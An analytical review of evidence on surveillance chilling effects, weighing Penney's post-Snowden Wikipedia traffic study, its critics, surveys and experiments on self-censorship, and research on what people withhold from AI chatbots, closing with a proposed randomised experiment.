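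Salzberg looked at each article separately. He reasoned that if the disclosures had reversed a rising trend, views should have peaked in May 2013. Only two of the 48 articles peaked that month; 35 peaked earlier and 11 later. Page views of the Iran article, for instance, were highest in January 2012 and declined erratically afterwards.

The count is less damaging than it appears. Views of a single article rise and fall with the news, so its highest month is a poor guide to the underlying trend. The period before June makes up 17 of the 32 months, so if peaks fell at random, about 25 or 26 articles would have peaked before June, but 37 did. Views were generally higher in the earlier period, as Salzberg accepts for many of the articles. The disagreement is over when views started to fall and why.

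Another of Salzberg's objections is mistaken. Half of the monthly totals lie outside the 95% confidence band around Penney's trend lines, and Salzberg argues that a proper band would contain about 95% of them. But a confidence band shows the uncertainty about the line's position, so individual months can lie well outside it even when the model is sound.

Salzberg's argument about the date is stronger. Penney's equation allows for only one break, at a date the researcher chooses. If views began to fall in April, a model with its break in June would still show a drop in June. The 47 articles got the most views in April 2013, when two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. People read about terrorism after an attack and then lose interest, so views in June would probably have been lower than in April even without Snowden's disclosures.

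Penney (2019) answered in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that adding the articles' views together is standard practice because it removes the noise of individual pages. Medians, which a few popular articles cannot dominate, also showed a significant drop. The four large country articles that Salzberg had singled out were among the least sensitive of the 48, with combined scores of 1.71 to 1.85 against an average of 2.15, so a chilling effect should be weakest there. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose until June 2013, dropped abruptly and then declined.

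That is a good answer to the complaint about averaging but a weaker one to the complaint about Boston, because people would look up the same topics after a bombing that they would hesitate to look up under surveillance. Views of "ammonium nitrate" reached 138,363 in April 2013, nearly three times the average of the months on either side. Penney replaced that figure with the average of those two months and still found a significant drop in June.

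Penney also used cross-validation to rule out an earlier turning point, comparing models with breaks in March, April, May and June. This procedure leaves out one data point at a time and checks how well each model predicts it. It is a suitable test for the date of the break, but it cannot identify the cause, since a wave of interest that started in April and had ebbed by June could also produce a break in June.

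Penney's equation also has no term for the seasons. Salzberg noticed a trough in the summer of 2012, but the data include no other summer before the disclosures, so it is hard to tell an ordinary summer lull from a reaction to the news without looking at other articles for comparison.

Salzberg raised two further points that matter little to the main question. Two of the articles, "Recruitment" and "Fundamentalism", had identical counts in 30 of the 32 months, apparently because of a copying error, but he found that this made little difference to the original analysis. He also objected that the data could not separate the effects of the programme at issue in the lawsuit from those of the agency's other programmes. A court deciding that case might need the distinction, but readers who avoided Wikipedia because the government seemed to be watching were chilled regardless of which programme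 was responsible.

### How long people stayed away

A lasting change of habit would do much more harm than a brief scare, but the evidence for one is thinner. Penney argues that the effect was long-term and possibly permanent, because views of the 47 articles went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000. This finding depends on leaving out the article "Hamas". With it included, the trend remained slightly upward after June 2013 and the change in slope was not significant.

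Removing "Hamas" is reasonable, since its second spike came one month before the end of the series, where a single extreme value can easily tilt a trend line. But the remaining downward slope has other possible explanations. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in The Signpost, praises the study's thoroughness but notes that its counts cover only desktop computers. Readers were moving to phones in those years, and anyone who looked up the Taliban on a phone would not have been counted. That gradual shift could explain part of a slow decline, though not a sudden drop. It also affects the comparison with Wikipedia as a whole, because Penney's appendix uses views from all platforms for that comparison.

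Salzberg extended the series with data from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the levels before June 2013. This is evidence against a permanent fall in readership, but the newer Wikimedia Foundation counts can include mobile readers, so the result depends on how comparable they are to the older counts. Readership could also have returned to its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the disclosures. This can't be tested, because nobody knows how the old trend would have continued over five years.

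Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found a weak, brief reaction. According to Penney, Preibusch examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, between May 2013 and January 2014. People's behaviour changed straight after the disclosures, but the change "faded quickly". Slashdot's *Privacy Behaviors Changed Little After Snowden* reports that public interest rose less than it did for other major news events and subsided even though the press kept covering the story. Preibusch acknowledged that relying on Bing may have biased the results. Microsoft was one of the companies named in the disclosures, so the most worried users may have stopped using its search engine.

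Preibusch's results don't directly contradict Penney's, because the two measured different behaviour. Installing Tor takes more effort and technical confidence than skipping an article on car bombs, and people can lose interest in privacy tools but continue to feel that certain searches are unwise. Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* shows a similar pattern in curiosity about the agency itself. Google searches about the NSA rose sharply after the disclosures and soon began to decline, but were still roughly twice their earlier level when the post appeared. These figures measure interest in the NSA and provide little evidence about caution.

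After the disclosures, traffic to some sensitive subjects probably fell by several per cent beyond the general decline. Fear of surveillance is one good explanation, but nobody has shown that the effect lasted for years. Later writing tends to leave out these doubts. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of Wikipedia research, says the disclosures "led to chilling effects" in which people became less likely to look at sensitive topics.

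### What traffic cannot show

Wikipedia's traffic data counts page views rather than readers, so a 10% drop could mean that everybody read slightly less about terrorism, or that a small group with particular reason to fear the authorities stopped reading about it altogether. The monthly totals would be the same in both cases, but the second would be much more serious for the people affected.

The English Wikipedia counts do not record where readers live either, so some of the missing views may be those of readers outside the United States, who had different reasons to worry about an American agency. Marthews and Tucker could separate searches by country, and found that Americans and foreigners reacted differently to personally sensitive terms.

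Penney concedes that some of those who stayed away may have found the same information elsewhere, which the data cannot rule out. A student who avoided Wikipedia because of surveillance and borrowed a book about al-Qaeda instead has changed behaviour but has not lost any knowledge. The surge of interest in Hamas also suggests that caution has limits. Penney proposes that the wish to follow a war may have outweighed any worry about monitoring, or that the war may have brought in new readers who were never worried.

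Penney argues that the harm extends beyond individual readers, because people who avoid reading about terrorism are less able to take part in public debate about it. That is plausible, but page views don't show why people visited. The missing visits might include those of a voter trying to understand the news, someone following links out of boredom, and conceivably someone planning violence. Losing the first kind of visit is bad for democracy, losing the second matters less, and losing the third does not matter.

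Traffic data also don't record motives. The Mechanical Turk ratings suggest why a person might avoid a topic, but the raters were not the readers whose visits disappeared, and Penney warns against assuming that the two groups think alike. To find out why someone stayed away, a researcher has to ask them or run an experiment that changes what they believe about who is watching.

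## What surveys and experiments say about self-censorship

People in surveys and experiments may misremember what they did or exaggerate what they would do, and those already worried about surveillance may be more willing to answer questions about it.

### Writers and the general public

Four months after the first Snowden stories, PEN American Center, a writers' organisation that defends free expression, hired a research firm to survey its members. In *Chilling Effects* (2013), PEN reported that 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because they thought the government was monitoring them. The same share had refrained from searches or website visits that might look suspicious, and 24% had avoided certain topics on the phone or by email. One writer, worried about how searches for "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters" would look, dropped the idea of a book about civil defence in the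 Cold War.

PEN emailed 6,570 members, and 528 (8%) completed the survey. The report gives a margin of error of four percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, and the respondents were not a random sample because they chose whether to complete a questionnaire about surveillance. If nobody who ignored the email had avoided a topic, the true share among members would be little more than 1%. The research firm pointed to a possible bias in the other direction, since the most anxious members may have refused to discuss internet surveillance online. The survey is therefore good evidence that about 84 writers had avoided a topic, but it doesn't reliably measure how common this was.

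The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, used a much better sample. *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015) surveyed 475 adults from a panel designed to represent the whole country. The invitation mentioned only "current issues, some of which relate to technology", which gave people with strong views on privacy less reason to join than PEN's email did. Some selection remained, because fewer than a third of the people Pew originally invited answered this survey.

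Of those surveyed, 87% had heard of the government's programmes, and 34% of those who had heard of them had done something to hide or shield their information from the government. Many of these steps, such as changing privacy settings (17%) or uninstalling an app (13%), do not necessarily restrict what people say or read. Two responses came closest to a chilling effect. 13% had avoided certain terms in online communications, and 11%, equivalent to about one in ten of all American adults, had avoided search terms they thought might attract scrutiny. One respondent worried that a search might look suspicious "even if my reason is pure curiosity".

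Such fears had some basis in public opinion. In the same survey, 65% thought it acceptable for the government to monitor an American who had searched for words related to explosives and automatic weapons.

Both surveys depend on people's own accounts of why they changed their behaviour. Someone who lost interest in Facebook may later give surveillance as the reason because it sounds more principled than boredom. Traffic data offer a partial check on one of Pew's findings. Ten per cent of those aware of the programmes said they had used a search engine that doesn't track their search history. Use of DuckDuckGo, one such search engine, increased from June 2013, according to a 2020 study by Rosso and colleagues summarised in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026).

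### What people say they would do

Penney, who conducted the Wikipedia study, also compared surveillance with other threats. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017), 1,212 people recruited through a crowdsourcing service in March 2014 read hypothetical scenarios and said how each would affect what they did online. The scenarios included monitoring by the government, monitoring by an internet company, and a vague new law against cyberbullying. In another, the respondent received a legal notice about something they had posted, similar to the notices copyright owners send under American law, and in the last, a friend received one.

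| Scenario | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for | Less likely to share content they made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 81% | 59% | 72% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| Legal notice to a friend | – | 76% | 77% | – |
| Company surveillance | – | 61% | 65% | – |
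| Law against cyberbullying | 39% | 69% | Answers spread almost evenly | 34% |

A personal legal notice had the largest effect on speech and sharing, while government surveillance had the largest effect on searching. (The 77% given in the article's discussion for the effect of a personal notice on searching appears to be the figure for a friend's notice.) Company surveillance had a smaller effect than government surveillance, by 17 percentage points for speech and 13 for searches. Most respondents still said they would be more careful if a company were watching, so a large part of the caution does not depend on the watcher being the government.

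The percentages are probably far too high as predictions of behaviour. In March 2014, nine months after the Snowden documents began to reveal actual government surveillance, 78% of Penney's respondents said that monitoring would make them more careful about searches. In Pew's survey less than a year later, only 17% of people who knew about the surveillance programmes had changed their use of search engines "somewhat" or "a great deal". The samples and questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that people overstate how they would react. It is easy to agree that one would be "more careful", and the phrase could describe anything from abandoning a subject to rewording a query.

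The ranking of the threats is more useful than the percentages, because if respondents tended to exaggerate, all the figures would be too high but their order might not change. Penney acknowledges that the respondents were volunteers and that nobody had validated the questions in earlier research.

### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

The 2017 survey rests on a theory of deterrence. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people avoid lawful speech for fear of being punished for it, because laws are uncertain and the legal system adds risks of its own. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, later extended the argument to surveillance and data gathering. He compared the harm to pollution because it can make a whole society more cautious even if the government threatens no one in particular.

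Penney's 2025 book *Chilling Effects* criticises the conventional theories and offers an alternative, which New Books Network's *Jonathon W. Penney, "Chilling Effects"* describes as a "new conformity theory". In this account, people who feel watched not only fall silent but also move towards what they think others expect of them. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) quotes Penney as saying that such behaviour is "deeply ingrained in our psychology through evolutionary processes". Chen (2026), in a *Book review* of Penney's work, describes the traditional theory as expecting Orwellian repression across society. Conformity can be much less visible, since people may keep talking but say safer things.

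The two theories make different predictions. If people fear punishment, they should be most cautious about subjects that carry legal risk, and more cautious when the likely penalty is larger. Clear legal protection, such as a warrant requirement, should reassure them. If people are conforming, those with unusual views should also hold back on subjects that carry no legal risk, while those with popular views may talk as freely as before. A warrant requirement would then help less, because people can feel judged by an observer who has no power to punish them.

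Penney's survey gives some support to both the deterrence and conformity theories. The strong effect of a personal legal notice on speech fits deterrence. The effect of company surveillance fits conformity better, since a company cannot prosecute anyone, but deterrence could also explain it if people expect companies to pass their data to the government. In PEN's survey, 78% of writers were very concerned about technology companies sharing data this way.

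### Experiments with reminders of surveillance

An experiment can separate the theories more clearly if it uses a lawful subject and varies only whether people think about being watched. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a journalism professor, did this in *Under Surveillance* (2016). Stoycheff started from the "spiral of silence", the theory that people are less likely to state political views publicly when they believe the majority disagrees. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* describes the study as examining how surveillance interacts with this tendency.

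In January 2015, Stoycheff gave 255 American adults an online questionnaire. A randomly selected group of 121 saw a message, repeated three times, saying that the National Security Agency monitors citizens' online activities and that the researchers could not prevent this. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write a post on the same subject. They also gave their own opinion of the air strikes and their impression of what most Americans thought. Stoycheff used the difference between these two answers to measure how far each person felt in the minority.

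The reminder did not reduce willingness to speak among participants as a whole or among those with minority views as a group. An effect appeared only when Stoycheff also took into account whether people thought government surveillance was justified. Among the majority who accepted it to some degree, the reminder made people with minority views less willing to speak, while those who agreed with most Americans remained willing. The reminder had no effect on participants who firmly rejected surveillance. The people most affected therefore included some who had agreed that they had "nothing to hide".

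This pattern fits conformity better than fear of prosecution, because opposing the air strikes was as legal as supporting them. But participants who thought most Americans backed the strikes could not disagree with the majority without also disagreeing with the government, so Stoycheff suggests that people may fear isolation from those in authority as well as from other citizens.

The result needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily. Dividing 255 people by reminder, opinion and attitude to surveillance leaves few in the groups that matter most, so chance could easily produce or exaggerate such a pattern. The participants also never actually posted a comment, and they gave their opinion of surveillance after the reminder, which may have changed that opinion. If it did, people who accepted surveillance after reading the reminder are not strictly comparable with people who accepted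 it without reading one.

Stoycheff continued this work with Liu and colleagues in *Privacy and the Panopticon* (2019), which considers deterrence alongside chilling effects, and in a 2023 experiment with 540 American participants. The experiment used cues that people routinely meet online. Some participants saw a privacy notice about cookies, which signalled surveillance, and others encountered content moderation, which signalled censorship. Festic and colleagues report that both cues provoked negative feelings but only the surveillance cue produced a chilling effect. A cookie notice is more realistic than a repeated warning about the National Security Agency, but it mainly makes people think of tracking by a website, so the result is weaker evidence about government surveillance.

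Festic and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023 and contacted them up to 19 times. Each time, they randomly varied the participants' exposure to accounts of "dataveillance", the automated and continuous collection of people's digital traces by companies and states. The participants then rated how comfortable they felt searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online. The topics included health, religion, dating and politics.

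People felt less comfortable with all three activities when their exposure was higher than usual for them. Because the study compared each participant with themselves at other times, stable differences in personality or politics cannot explain this result. The researchers also registered their hypotheses and design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a chance result afterwards.

The experiment did not reliably show that people with more total exposure were less comfortable than people with less. The effect of each account may fade before it can accumulate. Total exposure may also have varied too little to reveal a difference, since most people end up with fairly similar totals when chance decides each exposure separately. The finding does not rule out a lasting effect, but it does not support one either.

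People's comfort with searching also doesn't establish what they do, since a person may feel uneasy about searching for a symptom and search for it anyway. Festic and colleagues chose accounts of surveillance by both companies and governments, so it is unclear from the results how much of the unease was about governments.

Other experiments on data collection have had mixed results. Strycharz and Segijn (2024), whom Festic and colleagues also summarise, tested reactions to data collection for advertising in the United States and the Netherlands. The effects depended on the collection method and were more common among Americans. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) gave 500 mostly female Austrian students different kinds of information about data collection, and none of it significantly changed their behaviour. Festic and colleagues describe research on chilling effects as scarce. They say that surveys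 taken at a single moment cannot establish causes, and that most experiments have used unrepresentative samples in narrow settings.

### Who holds back most

Younger people reported more self-censorship in all three American surveys. Among PEN's members, 38% of writers under 50 had avoided a topic or seriously considered it, compared with 23% of older writers. In Pew's survey, 40% of adults under 50 who knew about the programmes had taken steps to shield their information, compared with 27% of older adults. Penney's survey found a small difference in the same direction on the questions about government surveillance. Greater anxiety does not seem to explain the pattern, at least among writers, because those under 50 followed the news about surveillance less closely. Younger people may do more of their talking and reading online, and so have more to change.

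In the Swiss experiment, older people, women and people with less education felt less comfortable online in general. However, accounts of surveillance did not have a detectably larger effect on any of these groups. A survey that asks only about comfort may therefore not separate general unease about the internet from a reaction to surveillance.

Women and men gave similar answers about government surveillance in Penney's survey. Women reacted more strongly to a personal legal notice and were slightly more careful about what they would say if a company was watching. But they were somewhat less likely than men to cut back on sharing in response to a law against cyberbullying. Penney suggests that some women might share more if such a law protected them from harassment, in which case a legal threat to some speakers could encourage others.

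In Penney's survey, people who followed the news about the National Security Agency more closely reported more caution. Pew similarly found that 16% of those who had heard "a lot" about the programmes had avoided certain search terms, compared with 9% of those who had heard "a little". News coverage could have caused this caution, but people who already distrusted the government may also have paid more attention to the news.

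In Pew's survey, behaviour differed notably with people's attitudes to surveillance but not with their party loyalty. Among people who had lost confidence that the programmes served the public interest, 15% had avoided certain search terms, compared with 5% of those whose confidence had grown. Stoycheff, by contrast, found that surveillance silenced people unless they firmly opposed it, but the two studies measured different behaviour. An opponent of surveillance might well hide a search from the government and still voice an unpopular opinion in public, perhaps on principle.

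Surveillance can even provoke people to speak. A political cartoonist told PEN that expecting phone taps under President Nixon had been an inspiration. Krueger (2005), whose survey Stoycheff discusses, found that people with minority opinions who thought the government was monitoring them took part in more online politics, though this may be because activists are more likely to suspect monitoring. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law took effect and found no direct reduction in political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully, which was associated with more political engagement. An average across all users could show little change even if some people spoke less and others spoke more.

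Among PEN's members, 34% of those who communicated with people abroad at least weekly had avoided a topic or seriously considered doing so, compared with 22% of the rest. Some were afraid for the other person, which can happen even when the speaker has nothing to hide. One writer avoided politics in a video call with a Palestinian author in the West Bank, in case a controversial remark made it harder for the author to travel.

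Surveys of democracies also leave out many of the people with the most to lose. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, used interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe to study how fear of the consequences changes behaviour. In a related study, *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'*, Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whom the state had placed under surveillance in Zimbabwe and described diverse effects. Such interviews can reveal reactions that survey designers would not think to ask about, but they cannot show how common those reactions are. The behaviour of people whom their government targets personally is also a poor guide to how most Americans behave after reading about the National Security Agency.

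### Concern without caution

Many people say they value their privacy but give their data away, which researchers call the privacy paradox. According to *Privacy online*, a post on the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, the term comes from a 2001 study by Brown in which online shoppers expressed concern about privacy but still handed over personal data if they got something in return. If stated concern has so little influence on behaviour, surveys about self-censorship may measure little more than opinion.

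The same post reports that newer research largely rejects the idea of a paradox, because the behaviour has several logical explanations. A shopper who gives a store an address gets a parcel within days, while any harm from the disclosure is uncertain and may come years later. Protecting one's privacy can also be difficult. More than half of the people in Pew's survey who knew about the programmes thought it would be hard to find tools to make them more private, and 39% did not know what anonymity software such as Tor was. Their failure to use such software is therefore weak evidence that they did not care about privacy.

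The same person can also disclose some things and self-censor others. A writer told PEN that surveillance had not affected their choice of subjects for research and writing, but that they no longer argued about politics by phone with a right-wing friend. A study of only the writer's books would have missed this chilling effect.

Some people stop reacting to surveillance because they get used to it, while others remain unhappy about it but conclude that resistance is pointless. Pew's respondents gave both kinds of reason for not changing their behaviour. One said, "I forget that I might be monitored", and another did not think changing was worth the effort. Habituated and resigned users both keep disclosing as before, so their behaviour does not distinguish them, but only the resigned users would welcome better protection.

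Habituation also affects what an experiment can measure. By the time of Stoycheff's study, most Americans had heard of the surveillance programmes, so the experiment compared a fresh reminder with ordinary background awareness rather than with no awareness. This could underestimate the total effect of surveillance, because both groups may already have been holding back. It could also overstate the effect on daily life, where people don't see a warning three times before deciding whether to write something.

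## Whether people hold back from AI assistants

Most research on what people keep from AI assistants covers privacy in general, so it cannot separate fear of the government from fear of advertisers, hackers or the provider's staff. The most direct evidence about government access comes from interviews with 18 Americans about reproductive health. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied whether people believed the government could read their chats.

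### Abortion and immigration

For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed people who had asked a general-purpose chatbot about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion and half in states where it is legal.

Nine of the 18 participants worried that the government would access or monitor sensitive chats, mainly those about abortion. Fifteen were comfortable with or neutral about asking a chatbot about reproductive health in general, but 12 were more wary of asking about abortion. In states that ban abortion, six participants avoided asking chatbots about it and gave legal risk as their main reason. Only two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five would ask and four would not, some because they feared legal consequences and some because they preferred other sources.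 A participant in Tennessee, which bans abortion, said that people in such states should assume their data "are going straight to the authorities".

This is a chilling effect in the strict sense, because fear of prosecution stopped people from asking for information. The difference between states fits the deterrence theory, which predicts more caution where the legal risk is greater. But the numbers are tiny, and some answers describe what people would do, not what they had done. The study also left out anyone too frightened to ask a chatbot about reproductive health, so it may have missed the people most affected.

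Fifteen participants withheld information from chatbots, usually by leaving out their name, age or symptoms, or by turning a personal question into a general one. One of them said that vague questions got vague answers. Another, in Tennessee, wanted to ask about a miscarriage but decided not to. She had rated her concern about privacy at only 2 out of 10, so a survey measuring concern would probably have missed that she held back. She did not mention the government as her reason. A participant in Virginia, where abortion is legal, opened a separate account and used a private browser and a VPN, which hides a user's IP address, to ask about period cramps.

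Immigrants may worry more about being identified than about what they say. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) reports interviews with "navigators", who help people with limited English use services such as health care. One worked with families who refused to get driver's licences because they feared officials would find them. Most navigators thought their clients would tell an AI system their symptoms but would be less willing to log in and save the chat. This evidence is second-hand, and one navigator thought the families he worked with rarely had such concerns.

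### Surveys of chatbot users

A larger survey found no sign that users object to government agencies more than to other recipients of their chats. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each read 30 short scenarios, called vignettes, in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning this was. The vignettes randomly varied seven factors:

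- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency
- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose, such as advertising or fighting terrorism
- the type of conversation
- whether the user had consented or at least knew
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether identifying details remained in the text

Only the last three had a detectable effect. The table shows how some of the changes moved the average ratings on a 100-point scale. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

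| Change in the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| A government agency instead of a hospital | −0.23 | +0.69 |
| Fighting terrorism instead of improving the user's experience | −1.41 | +0.50 |
| User not informed, instead of asked in advance | −4.15* | +2.42* |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03* | +2.33* |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36* | +1.12 |

The margin of error on the government figures is a little over two points, so the survey probably did not miss a large average difference. Respondents disliked almost every transfer of their chats, with average ratings of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern, and may have seen little reason to distinguish between recipients. (The published table repeats two of the recipient figures in the rows for location, apparently by mistake, but this does not affect the government result.)

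These findings are compatible with the interviews about abortion. "A government agency" could be a public health department, and no vignette mentioned an investigation or prosecution. People may care little about sharing data with the government in general, but a great deal if it could punish them for what they asked. The survey also measured opinions about sharing data and did not ask whether people would write less as a result.

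On average, the respondents doubted that their chats would stay private, but 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, 27% their mental health and 13% legal questions. Worry did not keep people away from these subjects altogether, though the figures don't measure what they left out.

*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 American chatbot users, recruited through social media and acquaintances without mentioning privacy. The respondents were younger and better educated than the general population. About 61% felt uncomfortable sharing personal information with a chatbot. Most were reluctant to share a credit card number (95%) or medical information (70%), but fewer were reluctant to share their political affiliation (29%) or religion (19%). This suggests that they worried more about theft than about the government, which has little use for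 a card number but might be interested in someone's politics. None of the survey's privacy questions mentioned the government.

Some users may be relaxed only because they don't know who can obtain their chats. KVIA reported a survey of 1,000 people by the law firm Kolmogorov Law, in which 56% of AI users had asked AI for legal advice and half did not know that courts can subpoena these conversations. A law firm has a commercial interest in such a result, so the figures are only a rough guide. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes interviews with 21 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support. According to Kaleva and colleagues, those users often assumed that HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, protected what they wrote. They might say less if they learned that it generally does not.

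Low use of chatbots for sensitive subjects can also have causes unrelated to surveillance. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people in 17 countries about 15 situations involving health or relationships. LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, though the true difference could be close to zero. They worried about privacy, but also that chatbots would flatter them or weaken their thinking.

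### Why people confide in machines

People sometimes tell a machine things they would hide from a person. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this with health interviews by a "virtual human", an on-screen character. They varied whether a person or software operated the character and, separately, which of the two participants believed was operating it. Those who thought they were talking to a computer were less reluctant to disclose information and tried less to manage the impression they gave. Who actually operated the character affected only participants' ratings of how easy it was to use.

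According to HealthExec's *Patients share more with virtual docs*, the researchers told one group that the conversation was automated and unobserved, and the other that a person in another room was controlling the character. The groups therefore differed in whether they believed someone was observing them, as well as in whether they believed the character was automated. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes the researchers' explanation that people are more honest when they feel "that no one is observing or judging". If that is correct, people should become less candid with an assistant once they believe that someone may read the chat later. No existing experiment comes closer to testing the effect of perceived access, but the supposed observer was present during the interview and had no power to prosecute anyone.

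Other research has not consistently found that machines encourage disclosure. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about whether they saw or heard things that others did not. Willingness to disclose was highest with a doctor face to face (4.78), lower with a doctor through a computer (4.23) and lowest with a chatbot (3.85). The gap between the chatbot and the online doctor could be due to chance. The online doctor group also agreed almost as strongly as the chatbot group that they were reading a chat with a machine, so many of them seem to have missed that it was with a doctor. The study is better evidence about meeting a doctor in person than about the difference between humans and machines.

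People may also disclose more to a machine as they become familiar with it. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks and gradually told it more. In earlier work by the same researchers, people shared more with a human than with a robot.

Assistants encourage disclosure by sounding sympathetic and asking follow-up questions. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked at length about their father's death with a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations. A few used only text because they feared getting carried away when talking by voice. Others found the sympathy manipulative when the chatbot had just failed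 at a task.

People may also want to keep things from family and friends, not just the government. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) reports interviews with 14 students, one of whom found an AI system easier to talk to because it "doesn't know your family, doesn't know your friends". Talking to an assistant protects this student from gossip, though the police could still obtain the chat. Some of the students had also used AI to prepare for visa applications, even though the government decides the outcome.

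A promise to forget can make people more comfortable, at least at first. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a stranger and promised to forget each conversation with one that promised to remember. People felt more comfortable with the stranger when the first conversation was about loneliness, but the difference was not significant when it was about hobbies. The experiment varied what the chatbot promised to remember, not who could read the chat, and the researchers logged both groups' messages to count the words.

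*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that 34% of participants doubted that privacy controls would work as advertised. Forty people said such controls would make them want to be more honest but doubted that the controls would protect them.

### Why growth in use does not settle the question

The number of people using AI assistants has kept growing even as court orders for chats have made the news, so fear is unlikely to be driving people away in large numbers. But users could be staying and saying less. For example, if 100 users each tell an assistant 20 sensitive things a month, and a year later 150 users each tell it 15, the monthly total rises from 2,000 to 2,250 even though each user reveals a quarter less. All 18 people in the reproductive health study used chatbots, and 15 of them withheld information.

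Growth can also change the mix of users. If a few worried users leave and many unworried ones join, the average user becomes less cautious even though nobody has changed their mind.

Downloads of Claude rose in 2026 after Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The rise suggests that a company's stand on surveillance can attract users, but it is poor evidence about chilling effects. Some people may have downloaded Claude to support Anthropic politically, and others may have just heard of it for the first time. Download figures also don't show whether people had held back from another assistant or told Claude more. The dispute was about how the government could use Claude, while a chilling effect depends on whether people think the government can read their chats. Anthropic,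 like its competitors, must answer valid legal demands for those chats.

### From searches to chats

The studies of Google and Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures are more relevant to AI assistants if people treat a chat like a search. Tran and colleagues found no significant difference between how sensitive people considered their chatbot conversations and their browsing history. But 11 of the 18 participants in the reproductive health study thought chatbots were riskier than the other sources they had used, which included search engines. Four differences between searches and chats could affect how people react to surveillance.

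A search is usually a few words, while a chat can run to pages. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article about Christakis's comparison of chatbots, calls the depth of disclosure the most important difference between search and chat. Someone afraid to search for a term has to avoid it or reword it, but a chat user can still ask about the subject and leave out the revealing details. A count of topics like the one in the Wikipedia study would therefore miss much of the chilling effect on chats.

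Anyone can read Wikipedia without an account, but 84% of the ChatGPT users in the survey by Tran and colleagues had a ChatGPT account. An account ties a question to a name or email address more directly than an IP address does, which should make people more cautious. The immigrants who were willing to describe their symptoms but not to log in fit this pattern.

An assistant that remembers past chats gives users a reason to keep confiding in it. One of the international students stayed with ChatGPT "because it has my history". Memory may also make caution less effective, because someone who becomes worried today may have revealed the important facts months ago.

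A search engine can list divorce lawyers, but an assistant can also comfort the person getting divorced. Someone who badly needs that comfort may not think about whether the government could read the conversation, or may decide the risk is worth taking.

Long conversations tied to a user's identity give people more reason to be careful, while the assistant's memory and emotional support encourage them to keep talking. The post-Snowden results are therefore a reasonable guide to whether people hold back on subjects they consider legally dangerous, but not to how much. The timing also differs, because Snowden's disclosures surprised people who already had settled habits, whereas everyone who uses ChatGPT started years after that news. The people most afraid of surveillance may never have started using it.

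### An experiment that could settle it

Court rulings on chat logs may provide natural experiments, but the news would reach many users at once and could coincide with other changes. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could ask regular users to have two conversations with an assistant, one about a real health, legal or political concern and the other about cooking. Each person would see one of three notices, chosen at random, above both chats:

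- a reminder that the assistant can make mistakes
- a statement that the provider's staff may read the conversation
- a statement that the government may obtain the conversation with a warrant

All three statements could be true, so the researchers would not need to deceive anyone. The reminder about mistakes would show how people behave when a notice has nothing to do with privacy. If the warning about the government changed the sensitive conversations but not the ones about cooking, general annoyance with the notice probably wouldn't explain the change.

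To find out whether people hold back, researchers would have to measure disclosure in the chat itself, because people may not notice that they are saying more or less. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who talked to a model with memory did not report disclosing more than other participants, but their conversations may have contained more personal information.

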